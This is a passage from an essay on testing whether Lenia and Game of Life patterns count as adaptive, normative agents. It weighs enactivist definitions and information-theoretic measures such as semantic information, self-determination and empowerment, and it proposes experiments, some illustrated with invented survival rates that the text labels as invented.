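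Horibe and colleagues used two measures of adaptivity, both based on the total energy in the last 2,000 steps. "Diversity of metastable configurations" is how much the average energy varies between runs, and "time instability" is how much the energy fluctuates within a run. Both were high for settings that produced an irregular, wandering cluster that they call a "worm". They conclude that the worm is adaptive because it keeps its structure while changing shape.

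Neither measure involves a limit of viability. The number of particles is fixed, and the researchers set no condition under which a pattern would count as dead. Variety could sometimes help a system survive, but their experiment does not test this.

The diversity measure even ranks the three invented systems in the wrong order. If each system receives a single random push of up to 5 units in either direction and then settles, and its final position is used in place of its energy, the standard deviation is about 2.9 for the inert system, 1.1 for the edge-sensitive one and 0 for the returning one. The inert system scores highest because it does nothing to correct its position. Horibe and colleagues acknowledge that their indicators have "not been correctly defined" and propose mapping the energy landscape to improve them. The map would clarify how many stable states there are, but a tester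 would still need to know which changes threaten the pattern's existence.

| Study | Limit of viability | What triggers the response | Effect of the response on survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cool and colleagues | Located roughly, through fatal patches | Deformation by a hidden region | Not isolated |
| Barandiaran and Egbert | Derived from the metabolism | A change in food | Shown, by comparing cells with and without behaviour |
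| Egbert and colleagues, 2010 | Not tested | The level of the cell's own metabolic product | Not measured |
| Agmon and colleagues | Expected lifespan | A disturbance of the protocell's form | Measured as a change in lifespan |
| Horibe and colleagues | None | Stretching | Not measured |

No study in the table tests every part of Di Paolo's definition. Together, the two chemotaxis models come closest, because behaviour can rescue a cell from a precarious state in one and depends on the cell's own metabolism in the other.

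### Measuring early responses and disabling them

A test for adaptivity should start by locating the boundary between life and death. *Viability Space Decomposition* (2026) gives a method for differential-equation models that have such a boundary. The method samples many starting states, follows each one to survival or death, and then finds the surfaces that separate the outcomes. The paper applies it to a cell without behaviour, a cell that moves between two opposing food gradients, and two interacting cells. Lenia has too many possible states to map completely, but a tester could increase one kind of damage in small steps until the pattern dies, and repeat this at different places on its body.

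The tester should then bring the system part of the way to the limit and measure what it does before it recovers or dies. For a Lenia pattern, the tester could inflict 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the fatal damage and record the change in heading, speed and growth at each level. A response that appears only at the higher levels would resemble that of the edge-sensitive system. If the response is proportional to the damage, it may only be a restoring force.

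Part 1 of the definition requires another comparison, between a growing threat and a receding one. The tester could move a hidden region towards the pattern in one run and away from it in another, and compare the responses when the pattern is equally distorted. Because the next state of a Lenia grid depends only on its present state, the pattern can respond to the trend only if its present shape reflects that trend. If the responses are the same, the test provides no evidence that the pattern distinguishes approaching the limit from moving away from it.

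The last step is to disable the suspected regulation. *Semantic Information in MC* (2024) shows how to do this gradually with a simulated bacterium that swims towards food. Twenty-five steps into each run, the simulation reduced the bacterium's sensing to one of several lower levels. After more than 100 steps, the five mildest reductions had lowered viability only slightly, but the four most severe had lowered it considerably. Apart from a bacterium that the simulation killed, the one that could not adapt its behaviour at all did worst. A small reduction in regulation may therefore have almost no effect even when the regulation is essential, so the tester should keep reducing it until it is off.

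It is also necessary to check that disabling the regulation has not damaged something else. If the intervention removes only a response to threats, the system should do about as well as before when there is no threat. Here are some invented survival rates for a pattern that turns away from hidden regions:

| | Open grid | Hidden regions |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern left alone | 100% | 90% |
| Turns cancelled, regulation only | 98% | 40% |
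| Turns cancelled, with other damage | 45% | 40% |

The results in the middle row would be good evidence that turning protects the pattern. In the bottom row, the pattern does almost as badly without any threat, so the intervention itself is probably destroying it.

Cancelling the turns is difficult in Lenia because the same rule makes a pattern turn and keeps it in existence. A tester can instead pause the simulation after each turn, rotate the pattern back to its old heading and resume. Rotation on a square grid slightly blurs the pattern, so a control group should go through the same number of rotations but end up with the heading it had reached by turning. If the control group survives hidden regions much more often, the difference comes from the turn rather than the blurring.

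Even this would show only that turning helps the pattern survive, not that the pattern turns because its survival is at risk. Egbert and colleagues could separate the two by making a food useless without changing its concentration. The equivalent test in Lenia would check whether the pattern still turned when a hidden region deformed it just as much as before but no longer harmed it. There is no obvious way to do this, since the deformation itself causes the harm. If Barandiaran and Moreno are right that regulation needs a partly separate subsystem, such a pattern is robust but not adaptive. If regulation can be spread through the whole body, as in Agmon and colleagues' protocell, the pattern may still be adaptive, but the tester has no separate mechanism to disable.

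## Asking whose standard the test applies

Enactivists hold that an agent needs a standard of its own, by which things can go well or badly for it. They call this requirement normativity, and a robustness score doesn't directly show whether a Lenia pattern meets it. Hamon and colleagues wanted sturdy patterns, searched for them, and wrote the rule that decides which ones survived. A pattern that survives its obstacles might therefore succeed only by their standard, as a sandcastle that withstands a wave is a success for the child who built it but not for the sandcastle.

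### The three conditions of minimal agency

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde consider normativity one of three conditions that are jointly necessary and sufficient for minimal agency. They start by describing an agent, they hope uncontroversially, as a system that does something by itself, according to some goal or norm, in a particular environment.

The first condition is individuality. A pen, some paper and a lamp make a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. If every individual needed an observer to pick it out, the observer would need another, and so on without end. Barandiaran and his co-authors conclude that an agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings, as a cell does by rebuilding its membrane.

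The second condition, interactional asymmetry, requires the system to shape its exchange with the environment in a way that the environment typically does not. It is tempting to define this by energy, so that the agent is whichever side powers the interaction. But a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work, and gliding is still something the bird does. Statistical measures of influence also run into trouble. A person who dives off a cliff and a person who falls off it go through almost the same motion, apart from a split second at the start. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore settle for a weaker notion, modulation:

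$$\frac{dS}{dt} = F_Q(S,E), \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = G_Q(S,E), \qquad \Delta p = H_T(S), \quad p \in Q$$

Here $S$ is the state of the system, $E$ is the state of the environment, and $Q$ is the set of conditions that govern how they affect each other. The first two equations are symmetric between system and environment. In the third, the system changes one of the conditions, $p$, during some interval $T$. For example, the diver's legs remove the support of the ground, and gravity causes nearly all the motion that follows. A system need not change conditions all the time, and in the extreme case it may only be able to end an interaction.

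The third condition for agency is normativity, which requires that a system can fail at what it is doing by a standard of its own, not just by an observer's judgement of the result. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from the person's own body and change how it interacts with the world, but they are not actions, because they are not governed by any standard of the person's. A planet's motion does not meet the condition either, because a planet cannot fail to obey gravity.

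Barandiaran and colleagues illustrate the conditions with five cases:

| Case | Individual? | Source of the interaction? | Meets a norm of its own? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the osmosis benefits it | No |
| Person with Parkinson's tremors | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No, the mother is | Yes | No |
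| Bacterium whose metabolism guides its swimming | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

They then describe a kind of organisation that would satisfy all three conditions. It is a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other and enables at least one other, and each would tend to run down if isolated. The network's norms are the conditions it needs to keep going. The network is an agent if it also modulates its exchange with the environment in a way that helps maintain some of its processes. Living things can satisfy this definition, but the processes could also be habits or patterns of brain activity, so an agent doesn't have to be alive.

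### How the conditions apply to a Lenia pattern

Hamon and colleagues' patterns can reasonably be considered individuals if growth counts as production. A moving pattern continually rebuilds itself, whether or not anyone has defined its boundary.

Interactional asymmetry is harder to establish. In the basic obstacle test, the pattern cannot change the disks, so $dE/dt$ is zero. The pattern can only leave. Turning away from a disk might be enough, since the definition accepts ending an interaction as a limiting case, but a rubber ball that bounces off a wall might then also qualify.

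Hamon and colleagues say that to turn, the pattern has to "sense" the disk through its own deformation, "communicate" this across its body and reach a collective "decision" about where to grow. What happens after the damage does depend on how the pattern is organised, which makes it unlike passive osmosis. But the ball's bounce also depends on the ball's structure, so this dependence isn't enough to make the turn a decision.

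The modeller has to choose what $p$ stands for, so the equations alone do not resolve the matter. In Lenia, the rule stays fixed during a run and only the cell values change. A modeller could treat the pattern's heading as a condition that the pattern modulates, or as one more variable that the rule updates. Barandiaran and colleagues acknowledge that this is often the modeller's choice. They hope for a definition that researchers could apply almost automatically to a mathematical model, without knowing what its variables represent. Lenia would be a good place to try such a definition, since every variable and rule is known.

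Barandiaran and colleagues also require that the system as a whole produce the modulation. They would count a subsystem that applied a fixed norm regardless of the agent's current state as an outside constraint, even if it sat inside the agent's body. Lenia patterns have no such subsystem, so they fit this part of the definition well. The requirement is hard to reconcile with Barandiaran and Moreno's view that adaptive regulation needs a partly separate subsystem. The 2009 paper also leaves open how to classify reflexes, which help an organism but work largely independently of the rest of it.

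### The same behaviour from a different organisation

Two systems can respond identically to every test and still differ on all three conditions. Beer's glider and a program that imitates it would be such a pair. Beer recorded what each of the glider's two shapes does in each of the 16,777,216 possible surroundings. The program would store these results in a table and draw the glider as a single picture, like a character in an old video game. At each step, it would look up the surroundings in the table and redraw or delete the picture accordingly. With three bits for each entry, the table would take up about 13 megabytes.

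In Beer's one-step tests, the picture would have the same survival rate and cognitive domain as the glider, and would turn in the same cases. But no part of the picture would produce any other part. The program would keep the picture in existence, and the picture would "die" when an instruction deleted it.

Barandiaran and colleagues therefore argue that a judgement of agency has to rest on how the system is organised. They cite Marieke Rohde and John Stewart, who argue that attributing such properties from behaviour alone, if possible at all, is much less secure than studying the mechanism. Di Paolo likewise holds that one must examine a system's organisation, not only watch its responses. *Enactive artificial intelligence* (Froese and Ziemke, 2009) gives a similar principle from robotics. Its list of design principles, taken from the roboticist Rolf Pfeifer and his colleagues, includes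 a warning that clever-looking behaviour need not come from an equally intelligent mechanism.

Behavioural tests still provide good evidence of behavioural autonomy, meaning stable and flexible interaction with an environment, regardless of who or what defined the system's identity. The picture has as much behavioural autonomy as the glider, but it lacks constitutive autonomy, the production of its own identity through its own processes. Froese and Ziemke argue that an artificial system needs both constitutive autonomy and adaptivity for anything in the world to be significant from its own perspective, rather than only from the designer's.

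Behavioural tests can also provide evidence against agency. If a system responds to a threat in the same way whatever its own condition, it is probably not regulating itself. In Lenia, a tester can read the rule and alter any cell, so relating behaviour to organisation is easier than in an animal. Erasing part of a pattern already goes beyond watching it, but even erasure can mislead. If a tester erased half of the lookup program's picture, the program would redraw the whole picture at the next step. The tester would need to read the program to see that the new half came from a stored image and not from the remaining half.

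### The experimenters' goals and the pattern's own

Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that researchers should not treat a system as a model of agency if it satisfies only norms "imposed from outside", for example when it is optimised towards an externally fixed function. Hamon and colleagues' search in Lenia is an optimisation of this kind, because the researchers chose where a pattern should end up, what obstacles it should face and what would count as surviving.

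These choices raise different problems. The obstacles are the least troubling, since no organism chooses the hazards in its environment. The target positions shaped the rule and the starting square, but no target disk is on the grid during the tests, so the pattern is not failing at anything if it goes elsewhere. The search also evaluated patterns after only 50 steps, so it did not optimise for lasting 2,000, although a pattern that holds together at step 50 is presumably more likely to last.

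One reply to the objection is that evolution also shaped organisms from outside, and a bacterium did not choose to need sugar. But natural selection has no target and favours whatever keeps reproducing, whereas the Lenia search rewarded reaching a place that someone had picked. Selective breeding is a closer parallel. Breeders made greyhounds fast for racing, but a broken leg is bad for the greyhound as well as the owner. A system made for someone else's purposes can therefore still have norms of its own.

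Hamon and colleagues' random search strengthens this reply. It used no target positions or obstacles, yet it found 20 moving patterns that scored above 0.95. The researchers picked these out afterwards, but doing so did not change the patterns. Suppose that the random search and the goal-directed search produced exactly the same rule and starting square. The two patterns would then be identical in every cell at every step. If an origin in goal-directed search made a pattern's norms external, only the pattern from the random search would be a candidate for agency. Enactivists can hardly accept this, because their definition concerns a system's present organisation.

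The reply removes one reason for denying that a Lenia pattern has its own norms, but gives no reason to think it has any. The greyhound example works because we already believe that things can be good or bad for dogs.

The last choice is what counts as survival. Beer and colleagues distinguish extrinsic limits of viability, which someone imposes on a system, from intrinsic limits, which arise from its own organisation. A modeller who declares a simulated cell dead when some chemical falls below a chosen level has set an extrinsic limit. Hamon and colleagues' mass limits are also extrinsic, since nothing special happens to a pattern when its average mass doubles.

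For the glider, Beer and colleagues derived the intrinsic limit from its network of processes. They considered every arrangement of 78 cells, enough to hold a glider and the two rings around it. Of the $3.0 \times 10^{23}$ arrangements, about $1.4 \times 10^{17}$ have a glider in the centre, and about $1.8 \times 10^{14}$ of those still have one after the next step. The rest form the edge of the glider's viability region, where it still exists but is about to disintegrate. The cells that matter for its survival change from one step to the next and include some outside the glider, so a modeller could not have captured this by choosing a few variables in advance and setting a safe range for each.

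At least for the glider, this result counters the objection that survival must be a standard the experimenter invented. But an intrinsic limit is not enough to establish a norm. A two-by-two block in the Game of Life also has an intrinsic limit, since some surroundings destroy it, and few people would say that the block is trying to last.

### Whether anything in the grid is at risk

Enactivists usually fill this gap with precariousness, which means that a system's processes would run down if its other processes stopped sustaining them. The idea comes largely from the philosopher Hans Jonas. Unlike a stone, an organism continues to exist only if it keeps doing what its existence requires. Barandiaran and colleagues infer that an organism always has something it ought to do for its own sake, not for an observer's. Froese (2017), in *Life is precious because it is precarious*, likewise traces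 more refined norms to an individual's active adaptation, as opposed to passive disintegration.

Hamon and colleagues say they are looking for precarious self-constitution, but they use "precarious" differently from enactivists. They take precarious conditions to mean that bodies constantly undergo disruptions and breakdowns, and obstacles cause many disruptions. By this standard, a rock in a hailstorm is also precarious. For enactivists, precariousness concerns how a system's processes depend on one another, and it is present even when nothing disturbs the system. Adding more obstacles to the grid therefore tests a pattern harder without making it more precarious in this sense.

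A stricter definition of precariousness, taken literally, would exclude the sturdiest systems. According to *Reformalizing the notion of autonomy as closure through category theory* (2023), Di Paolo and Evan Thompson defined precariousness in 2014 as the property that the whole system cannot exist if any of the enabling relations between its processes ceases to hold. But a Lenia pattern that regrows after losing part of its body has survived the loss of some of those relations, and so has a person who lives on after losing a kidney. The 2009 wording is more workable because it requires only that each process would tend to run down on its own.

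Lenia largely meets the 2009 version. Under Orbium's rule, a single cell at the maximum value of 1 on an otherwise empty grid loses 0.1 at every step and reaches 0 after ten. Matter lasts only where other matter supports it. The Game of Life is similar but less clear-cut. A lone live cell dies at the next step, but one of the glider's two shapes includes a row of three live cells. On its own, this row becomes a blinker, which flips between horizontal and vertical forever. The isolated part therefore does not run down, although one can say that the glider's processes have stopped and a new network has started.

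This version is too broad. Each cell of the two-by-two block depends on the other three and would die alone, so the block is precarious in this sense even though it never does anything.

*The theoretical foundations of enaction* (Beer and Di Paolo, 2023) uses a glider to illustrate three kinds of fragility: systemic, processual and thermodynamic. It distinguishes them by which aspects of a system are hardwired from the outset and which are emergent, and so need constant maintenance to avoid disintegrating. In standard Lenia, the pattern is emergent, but the grid, the rule and the updating are hardwired. The pattern can fall apart, but it does nothing to obtain the updates, which can't run out. The computer uses electricity, but no pattern's behaviour affects the supply.

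Physicists and chemists draw a related distinction for real materials. *Motility at the origin of life* (2013) distinguishes dissipative structures, which a flow of energy or matter actively maintains, from inert structures, which merely resist decay. A Lenia pattern fits neither category because it needs constant rebuilding, but that rebuilding consumes no energy or matter in the simulation.

Some enactivists would consider this decisive. *Every body's gotta eat*, an Edinburgh thesis, argues that only systems that actively seek energy to rebuild themselves can truly "have their own existence as the goal of their operations". In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) also grounds agency in autonomous systems far from equilibrium. On this view, Lenia patterns have no needs that could give rise to norms.

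But a need for energy is not sufficient for agency, since even a candle flame needs a constant supply of wax and oxygen. *Life as Plasmas* (2026) follows the philosopher Mark Bickhard in separating simple self-maintenance, which a flame has, from recursive self-maintenance, in which a system switches between different processes as conditions change. A bacterium does this when it tumbles and then swims in a new direction. Recursive self-maintenance is closely related to adaptivity, so a tester who found a flow of energy would still have to show that the system regulates itself.

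Whether agency requires a need for energy depends on how far one takes the 2009 definition, which explicitly allows habits. One example is a simulated robot whose control system records its movements. When its sensors and motors return to a familiar combination of states, the robot tends to repeat what it did before. Each record strengthens with repetition and weakens with disuse. A pattern of movement can then sustain itself by making its own repetition more likely, and it can disappear while the robot remains intact. Arguably, the habit, rather than the robot, counts as an individual with its own conditions of viability. Some such habits also adjust to changes in the environment in ways that help them persist. Nothing in the simulation has to take in energy. Anyone who accepts this as minimal agency cannot reject Lenia patterns just because they need no energy to update, although they can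 still ask whether a pattern is sensitive to its own condition.

### Adding scarcity

Hamon and colleagues suggest making the Lenia environment more demanding, for example by requiring patterns to find food or energy, or by conserving mass. They consider Plantec and colleagues' Flow-Lenia a promising step because it conserves mass and lets several "species" of pattern share a grid. Matter that one species gains is unavailable to the others.

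Conserving matter makes it scarce but creates little need for it. A Flow-Lenia pattern alone on a grid will never use up its matter, and because that matter cannot vanish, the pattern cannot die in one of the ways ordinary Lenia patterns do. A living cell, however, has to replace the energy it uses even when it has no competitors.

A tester could bring Flow-Lenia closer to this by making matter slowly leak out of every region where it is concentrated and scatter across the grid. A pattern would then have to gather loose matter to keep its size. The tester could then compare a pattern at full size with the same pattern after it has shrunk, at the same distance from the same supply. If the smaller one moves towards the supply more readily, its behaviour depends on its condition. The tester would still have to check that its smaller size alone did not make it easier to turn.

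How the scarcity enters the model also matters. OpenLife's language-model agents die when their budget runs out because the researchers wrote a rule that kills them. A leak that applied to all matter on the grid would be a law of the simulated world, singling out no pattern, and any pattern that died from it would die because its own processes could no longer continue. The leak would therefore set an intrinsic limit of viability, while OpenLife's rule sets an extrinsic one. This gives Flow-Lenia an advantage over a program in which the modeller deletes anything with zero energy.

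### Objections to the enactivist standard

We have so far assumed that organisms have norms and asked whether Lenia patterns do too. Villalobos and Ward (2015), in *Living Systems*, question how enactivists justify that assumption. We don't say that a candle flame consumes wax because it seeks to preserve itself, and they ask what entitles us to talk differently about living things.

Villalobos and Ward compare enactivism with Maturana's theory of autopoiesis, from which it grew. Both describe an organism and its environment as parts of a continuous loop. What an animal senses affects how it moves, which in turn affects what it senses, so any choice of starting point is arbitrary. Maturana's followers stop there and treat life like any other natural phenomenon, without goals or norms. Enactivists go further; Evan Thompson, for example, argues that a system organised as a closed loop becomes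 a self with a perspective, for which some things matter and others don't. Villalobos and Ward reply that the loop alone does not justify this step, but they allow that enactivists might justify it on other grounds.

An enactivist can appeal to precariousness, but precariousness is a fact about what would happen if certain processes stopped, and a flame would also go out without oxygen. An enactivist can also reply that biology seems to need the language of success and failure, since a heart, unlike a river, can malfunction. A follower of Maturana can say that the observer supplies this contrast by comparing a particular heart with how hearts usually work. That is harder to defend for a whole organism, because its death is a real change in its organisation whether or not anyone makes a comparison. But Villalobos and Ward's opponents need to show that this change is bad, which does not follow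 from its being real.

Their account of the loop also creates a problem for interactional asymmetry. If convention decides whether an exchange starts with the animal or with its surroundings, the asymmetry has to come from something else. Barandiaran and colleagues seem to recognise this, since they begin with two symmetrical equations and put the asymmetry into the third, but they don't yet have a principled way to decide what belongs in it.

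If Maturana's followers are right, the objection from normativity no longer counts against Lenia, because bacteria have no norms of their own either. Hamon and colleagues would gain little from this. Their scores would still estimate a pattern's cognitive domain, Maturana's own concept, but if agency means acting for a purpose, calling that estimate a "degree of agency" would add nothing.

A different criticism comes from within the debate about norms. In *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, Barrett traces enactivists' interest in norms to a 2002 paper by Andreas Weber and Varela, who drew on Jonas, and finds a "problematic ambiguity" in how enactivists define value and normativity. For artificial systems, the claim that some conditions favour a system's continued existence should be kept separate from the claim that the system's behaviour is guided by the difference between better and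 worse conditions. Shade helps a snowman last longer, for example, without guiding anything the snowman does.

An open grid is good for a Lenia pattern in the same way that shade is good for a snowman. To show guidance, a tester would need evidence that the pattern's present condition affects what it does. Behaviour that is beneficial only because a search selected it is not enough. The search may explain why a pattern turns away from disks, but this does not show that the turn is a response to danger.

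Philosophers influenced by Ludwig Wittgenstein often set a higher standard. They hold that a norm requires a difference between being right and merely seeming right, and that this difference depends on a shared practice in which people can correct one another. By that standard, a bacterium has dispositions that help it survive but no norms, and the same would be true of any Lenia pattern. But this view makes it hard to say that things are going badly for a hungry or injured solitary animal by any standard except ours. Enactivists introduced their broader notion of a norm partly to cover such cases.

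### Disputes an experiment could settle

Some of these disagreements are about how a system works, and experiments can address them. Others are about which facts would justify calling it an agent.

| Question | Relevant experiment |
|---|---|
| Does a pattern's response depend on its own condition? | Present the same disk to a pattern at several stages of regrowth |
| Do its parts run down when isolated? | Copy fragments of different sizes onto an empty grid |
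| Does goal-directed search produce a different kind of organisation? | Run the same erasure tests on equally robust patterns from goal-directed and random search |
| Does a shortage change what a pattern does? | Compare full-sized and shrunken patterns in a leaky version of Flow-Lenia |
| Must an agent need energy? | None, unless people agree first on what agency is |
| Can anything be good or bad for a system without a mind or a shared practice? | None |

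In the first experiment, a half-regrown pattern would probably bounce off a disk differently even if it were not regulating anything, because its shape is different. Before running it, the tester should predict which response would protect a weakened pattern, such as a wider turn, and then check whether the change goes in that direction across many patterns.

No result in Lenia could force a follower of Maturana to accept purposive language, because the rule already determines everything that happens on the grid. Such language might still be useful, since someone who knew that a pattern avoids whatever threatens its core could predict its path without calculating thousands of cell values. But this convenience benefits the observer, and enactivists want to establish that something is at stake for the pattern.

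## Measuring the system's internal causes

A glider and a program that imitates it from a stored table can behave alike even though their behaviour has quite different causes. Several researchers have therefore tried to measure what produces a system's behaviour, most of them using information theory. But if a pattern and its surroundings change together, either could be driving the other, or something else could be driving both. *Information Measures of Complexity, Emergence, Self-organization, Homeostasis, and Autopoiesis* (2013), which sets out requirements for a numerical measure of autopoiesis, rejects mutual information for this reason. To identify the cause, a tester usually has to set the state of the system or its surroundings and see what follows.

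### How far a system determines its next state

Rodriguez Vergara and Husbands (2025), in *Proto-Cognitive Bases of Agency*, compare how much a system and its environment each influence the system's next state. They call the system self-determining at a given step if its own influence is greater. This is a weaker requirement than interactional asymmetry, because the system must control its own next state but need not modulate its exchange with the environment.

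They measure influence by entropy, the uncertainty about an outcome in bits. If $S$ is the system's present state, $E$ the state of its environment and $S'$ the system's next state, the two quantities are

$$H(S' \mid S{=}x) = -\sum_y p(y \mid x)\log_2 p(y \mid x), \qquad H(S' \mid E{=}e) = -\sum_y p(y \mid e)\log_2 p(y \mid e).$$

A self-determining system has a low value on the left because its present state largely determines what happens next, and a high value on the right because the environment alone does not determine it.

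The smallest example is one cell in the Game of Life, whose eight neighbours have 256 possible arrangements.

| Live neighbours | Number of arrangements | Cell's next state | Uncertainty if only the neighbours are known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28 | Same as now | 1 bit |
| 3 | 56 | Live | 0 |
| Any other number | 172 | Dead | 0 |

The cell's own state affects its next state only when it has exactly two live neighbours. If all arrangements of neighbours are equally likely, and the cell is equally likely to be live or dead, knowing its current state when the neighbours are already known adds an average of 0.11 bits of information about its next state. Knowing the neighbours when the cell's current state is already known adds 0.84 bits, so the neighbours have most of the control. These averages follow from the counts, though Rodriguez Vergara and Husbands do not give them.

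Rodriguez Vergara and Husbands then took ten small patterns, including both shapes of the glider, and ran each for one step in every possible arrangement of the cells around it, up to 16.8 million per pattern. For one of the glider's two ordinary changes of shape, they found only one alternative pattern, which accounted for 32 of 32,800 cases and gave an environmental entropy of 0.011 bits. By this measure, the change shows almost no self-determination. This is surprising because a glider moves on an empty grid while a block stays still, so the pattern's own state clearly matters there. The entropy value depends on which other patterns count as alternatives.

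They single out one transition, from an L-shaped pattern to a blinker, as the only case in which the system's influence exceeds the environment's. Their tables don't support this. Self-determination requires the environmental entropy to be higher than the system's, but for that transition the environmental entropy is 1.35 bits and the system's is 1.54. The environmental entropy is higher in six other entries. The procedure is therefore more useful at present than the results.

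To apply the measure, a tester needs to know what every state of the system does in every state of its surroundings. For Lenia, the tester would have to sample the surroundings and sort continuous forms into a manageable number of types. The sorting matters because Rodriguez Vergara and Husbands allow a pattern to change into a different one and still count as the same system, whereas Beer would consider a glider destroyed if it turned into a block.

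The measure partly answers the objection that a pattern merely goes where its surroundings push it. It doesn't address normativity, since it treats no outcome as better or worse for the system. A rock would score almost perfectly, because its state will be much the same tomorrow whatever the weather. Rodriguez Vergara and Husbands accept that self-determination is necessary but not sufficient for agency. They also point out a tension in their ideal, since a system whose state permits only one response has no room to decide anything.

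### Scrambling what a system knows

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, bring survival into the measurement. They define semantic information as the information about its environment that a system needs in order to go on existing. To find it, they break the correlation between system and environment and check whether the system does worse:

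$$\Delta V = V(p_{X_\tau}) - V(\hat p_{X_\tau}), \qquad \hat p(x_0, y_0) = p(x_0)\,p(y_0)$$

Here $X$ is the system, $Y$ is the environment, and $V$ is a viability function, which measures the extent to which the system still exists at a later time $\tau$. The distribution $\hat p$ has the same systems and environments as $p$, but pairs them at random.

Suppose some birds have hidden food in a forest and remember where. If an experimenter swaps the birds between forests, their memories become useless and more of them starve within a year. Swapping rocks between fields doesn't change how long the rocks last, and moving a hurricane to another stretch of warm ocean has little effect on it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert conclude that the birds have information that matters to their survival, while rocks and hurricanes have hardly any.

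This test works well on the controls that were a problem for robustness scores. The bowl never changes, so the ball in it can't carry information about it. Candle flames would keep burning if someone swapped them between similar rooms. If a thermostat's sensor were scrambled, the room would freeze, but the thermostat would stay intact.

A system can also have information that it doesn't need. In one of Kolchinsky and Wolpert's examples, an agent stands in the middle of a row of five places and has $\log_2 5$, or 2.32, bits of information about which one contains food. But the agent can reach food in the three middle places without moving, so it doesn't need to tell those three apart. Its semantic information, the least information that preserves its full viability, is 1.37 bits.

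The value of information can be negative. A mutant bacterium that detects food and swims away from it would do better if its sensing were scrambled. In this sense a system can get things wrong, which is part of what enactivists mean by normativity. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that a system is an autonomous agent to the extent that it has a large amount of semantic information.

Whoever chooses $V$ sets the standard that this measure applies. *The Physics of Life* (2025) describes the viability function as arising from the system's own dynamics rather than being imposed from outside. But Kolchinsky and Wolpert say explicitly that the scientist chooses it, though they hope someone could derive it from the system's attractors. The enactivist objection to external standards therefore still applies.

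The default measure of viability is minus the entropy of the system's state, because a living cell stays within a small range of states and a dead one drifts into many. In Lenia, however, a pattern that dies usually leaves an empty grid, which is a single state with zero entropy. A pattern that always died this way would therefore have the highest possible viability. A tester would have to use the probability of survival instead, which requires a survival criterion.

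Scrambling also takes a lot of computing. Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, tested a simulated forager that moves in a straight line until it detects food within a distance $R$, then turns towards the food and collects it once within a distance $r$. They added errors to its heading, drawn uniformly from a fraction $\eta$ of the full circle, and ran 10,000 lifetimes at each of 200 values of $\eta$. They had to consider only the direction of the nearest food, because the full set of correlations can be too large to handle.

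Small errors made almost no difference to the forager's lifespan, but it fell steeply once $\eta$ passed a threshold:

$$\eta_c = \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{r}{R}$$

If $r$ is half of $R$, the threshold is one sixth, which allows errors of up to 30 degrees to either side. A forager that sets off 30 degrees wrong still passes just close enough to collect the food. The forager therefore needs $\log_2 6$, or about 2.6 bits, each time it detects something, and greater precision is largely wasted.

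The result depends on the environment as well as the forager. Sowinski and colleagues calculate that when food is plentiful enough relative to the forager's speed, even a blind forager is practically immortal. Scrambling would then reveal no semantic information, although nothing inside the forager had changed. For the same reason, a bacterium in very steady surroundings could score near zero despite being fully alive.

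### A scrambling test for two equally robust patterns

Some Lenia patterns, as Cool and colleagues found, turn away from hidden regions of the grid. A tester who cancels these turns removes the turning itself as well as any link between the turn and the hazard. Scrambling removes only the link. Suppose that patterns A and B each survive 450 of 500 runs among hidden regions, so both have a robustness score of 0.90. The tester could proceed as follows:

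1. Record where the hidden region lay at each encounter, how distorted the pattern became and how far it turned.
2. Repeat the runs. After each turn, pause the simulation and rotate the pattern so that its turn matches one from another, randomly chosen encounter with similar distortion.
3. As a control for the blurring that rotation causes, rotate the pattern by the same amounts and then back again.
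4. Repeat step 2, but swap turns only between encounters in which the hidden region lay on the same side.

The survival rates below are invented, with 500 runs behind each.

| Treatment | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 90% | 90% |
| Rotated and rotated back | 89% | 88% |
| Turns swapped between all encounters | 87% | 52% |
| Turns swapped only between encounters on the same side | 88% | 86% |

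Compared with the rotation control, scrambling lowers pattern A's survival rate by 2 percentage points, which is within the sampling error of about 4, and pattern B's by 36. Pattern A apparently survives because it can withstand hidden regions wherever it goes, while pattern B survives because its turns suit the position of the hazard, a difference the robustness score could not have shown.

The bottom row shows how much information pattern B needs. If hazards are equally common on the left and the right, a hazard's side carries one bit. Preserving that bit restores nearly all of pattern B's survival, so the exact position of the region seems to matter little.

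The encounters need to be matched by distortion because a badly damaged pattern might otherwise receive the turn of a healthy one. The test would then disrupt the link between the pattern's condition and its behaviour, as well as the link between the hazard and its behaviour. Even with good matching, pattern B's result doesn't prove that it regulates itself, because the link between hazard and turn could still be a passive effect of its shape.

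### Counting a system's options

Another approach is to ask how much a system could influence what happens to it. Guckelsberger and Salge, in *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, use a quantity called empowerment, the greatest amount of information that a system's actions could carry into its later sensor readings:

$$\mathfrak{E}(s_t) = \max_{p(a_t)} I(S_{t+1}; A_t)$$

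In this formula, $A_t$ is the action, $S_{t+1}$ is the sensor reading that follows, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing actions in the present state $s_t$. For example, a robot might be able to sense its position and try to move north, south, east or west. In an open space the four actions have four distinguishable results, so its empowerment is 2 bits. In a corner, two of the actions leave it where it is, so there are three results and its empowerment is $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits. If someone switches the robot off, its empowerment is zero.

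Froese and Ziemke called for enactive AI, meaning systems with their own perspective. Guckelsberger and Salge propose empowerment as a value function for such systems. An agent that maximises its empowerment has no particular task but tries to keep its options open. On a narrow bridge in high wind, for example, it would prefer the middle to the edge, because being blown off would leave it unable to do anything. Guckelsberger and Salge argue that such an agent meets Di Paolo's definition of adaptivity, since it distinguishes tendencies towards the limit of its viability and acts on them.

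That argument depends on zero empowerment marking the limit of viability. Guckelsberger and Salge accept that a robot's organisation can remain intact when it is switched off, but count it as dead in the sense that it can't recover without help. However, someone who has fainted has almost no influence on what they sense, and usually recovers unaided. Someone who has taken a slow poison may have all their usual options for the next hour. Looking further ahead would capture the poison's effect, but the number of possible action sequences grows quickly, with four actions over ten steps giving more than a million.

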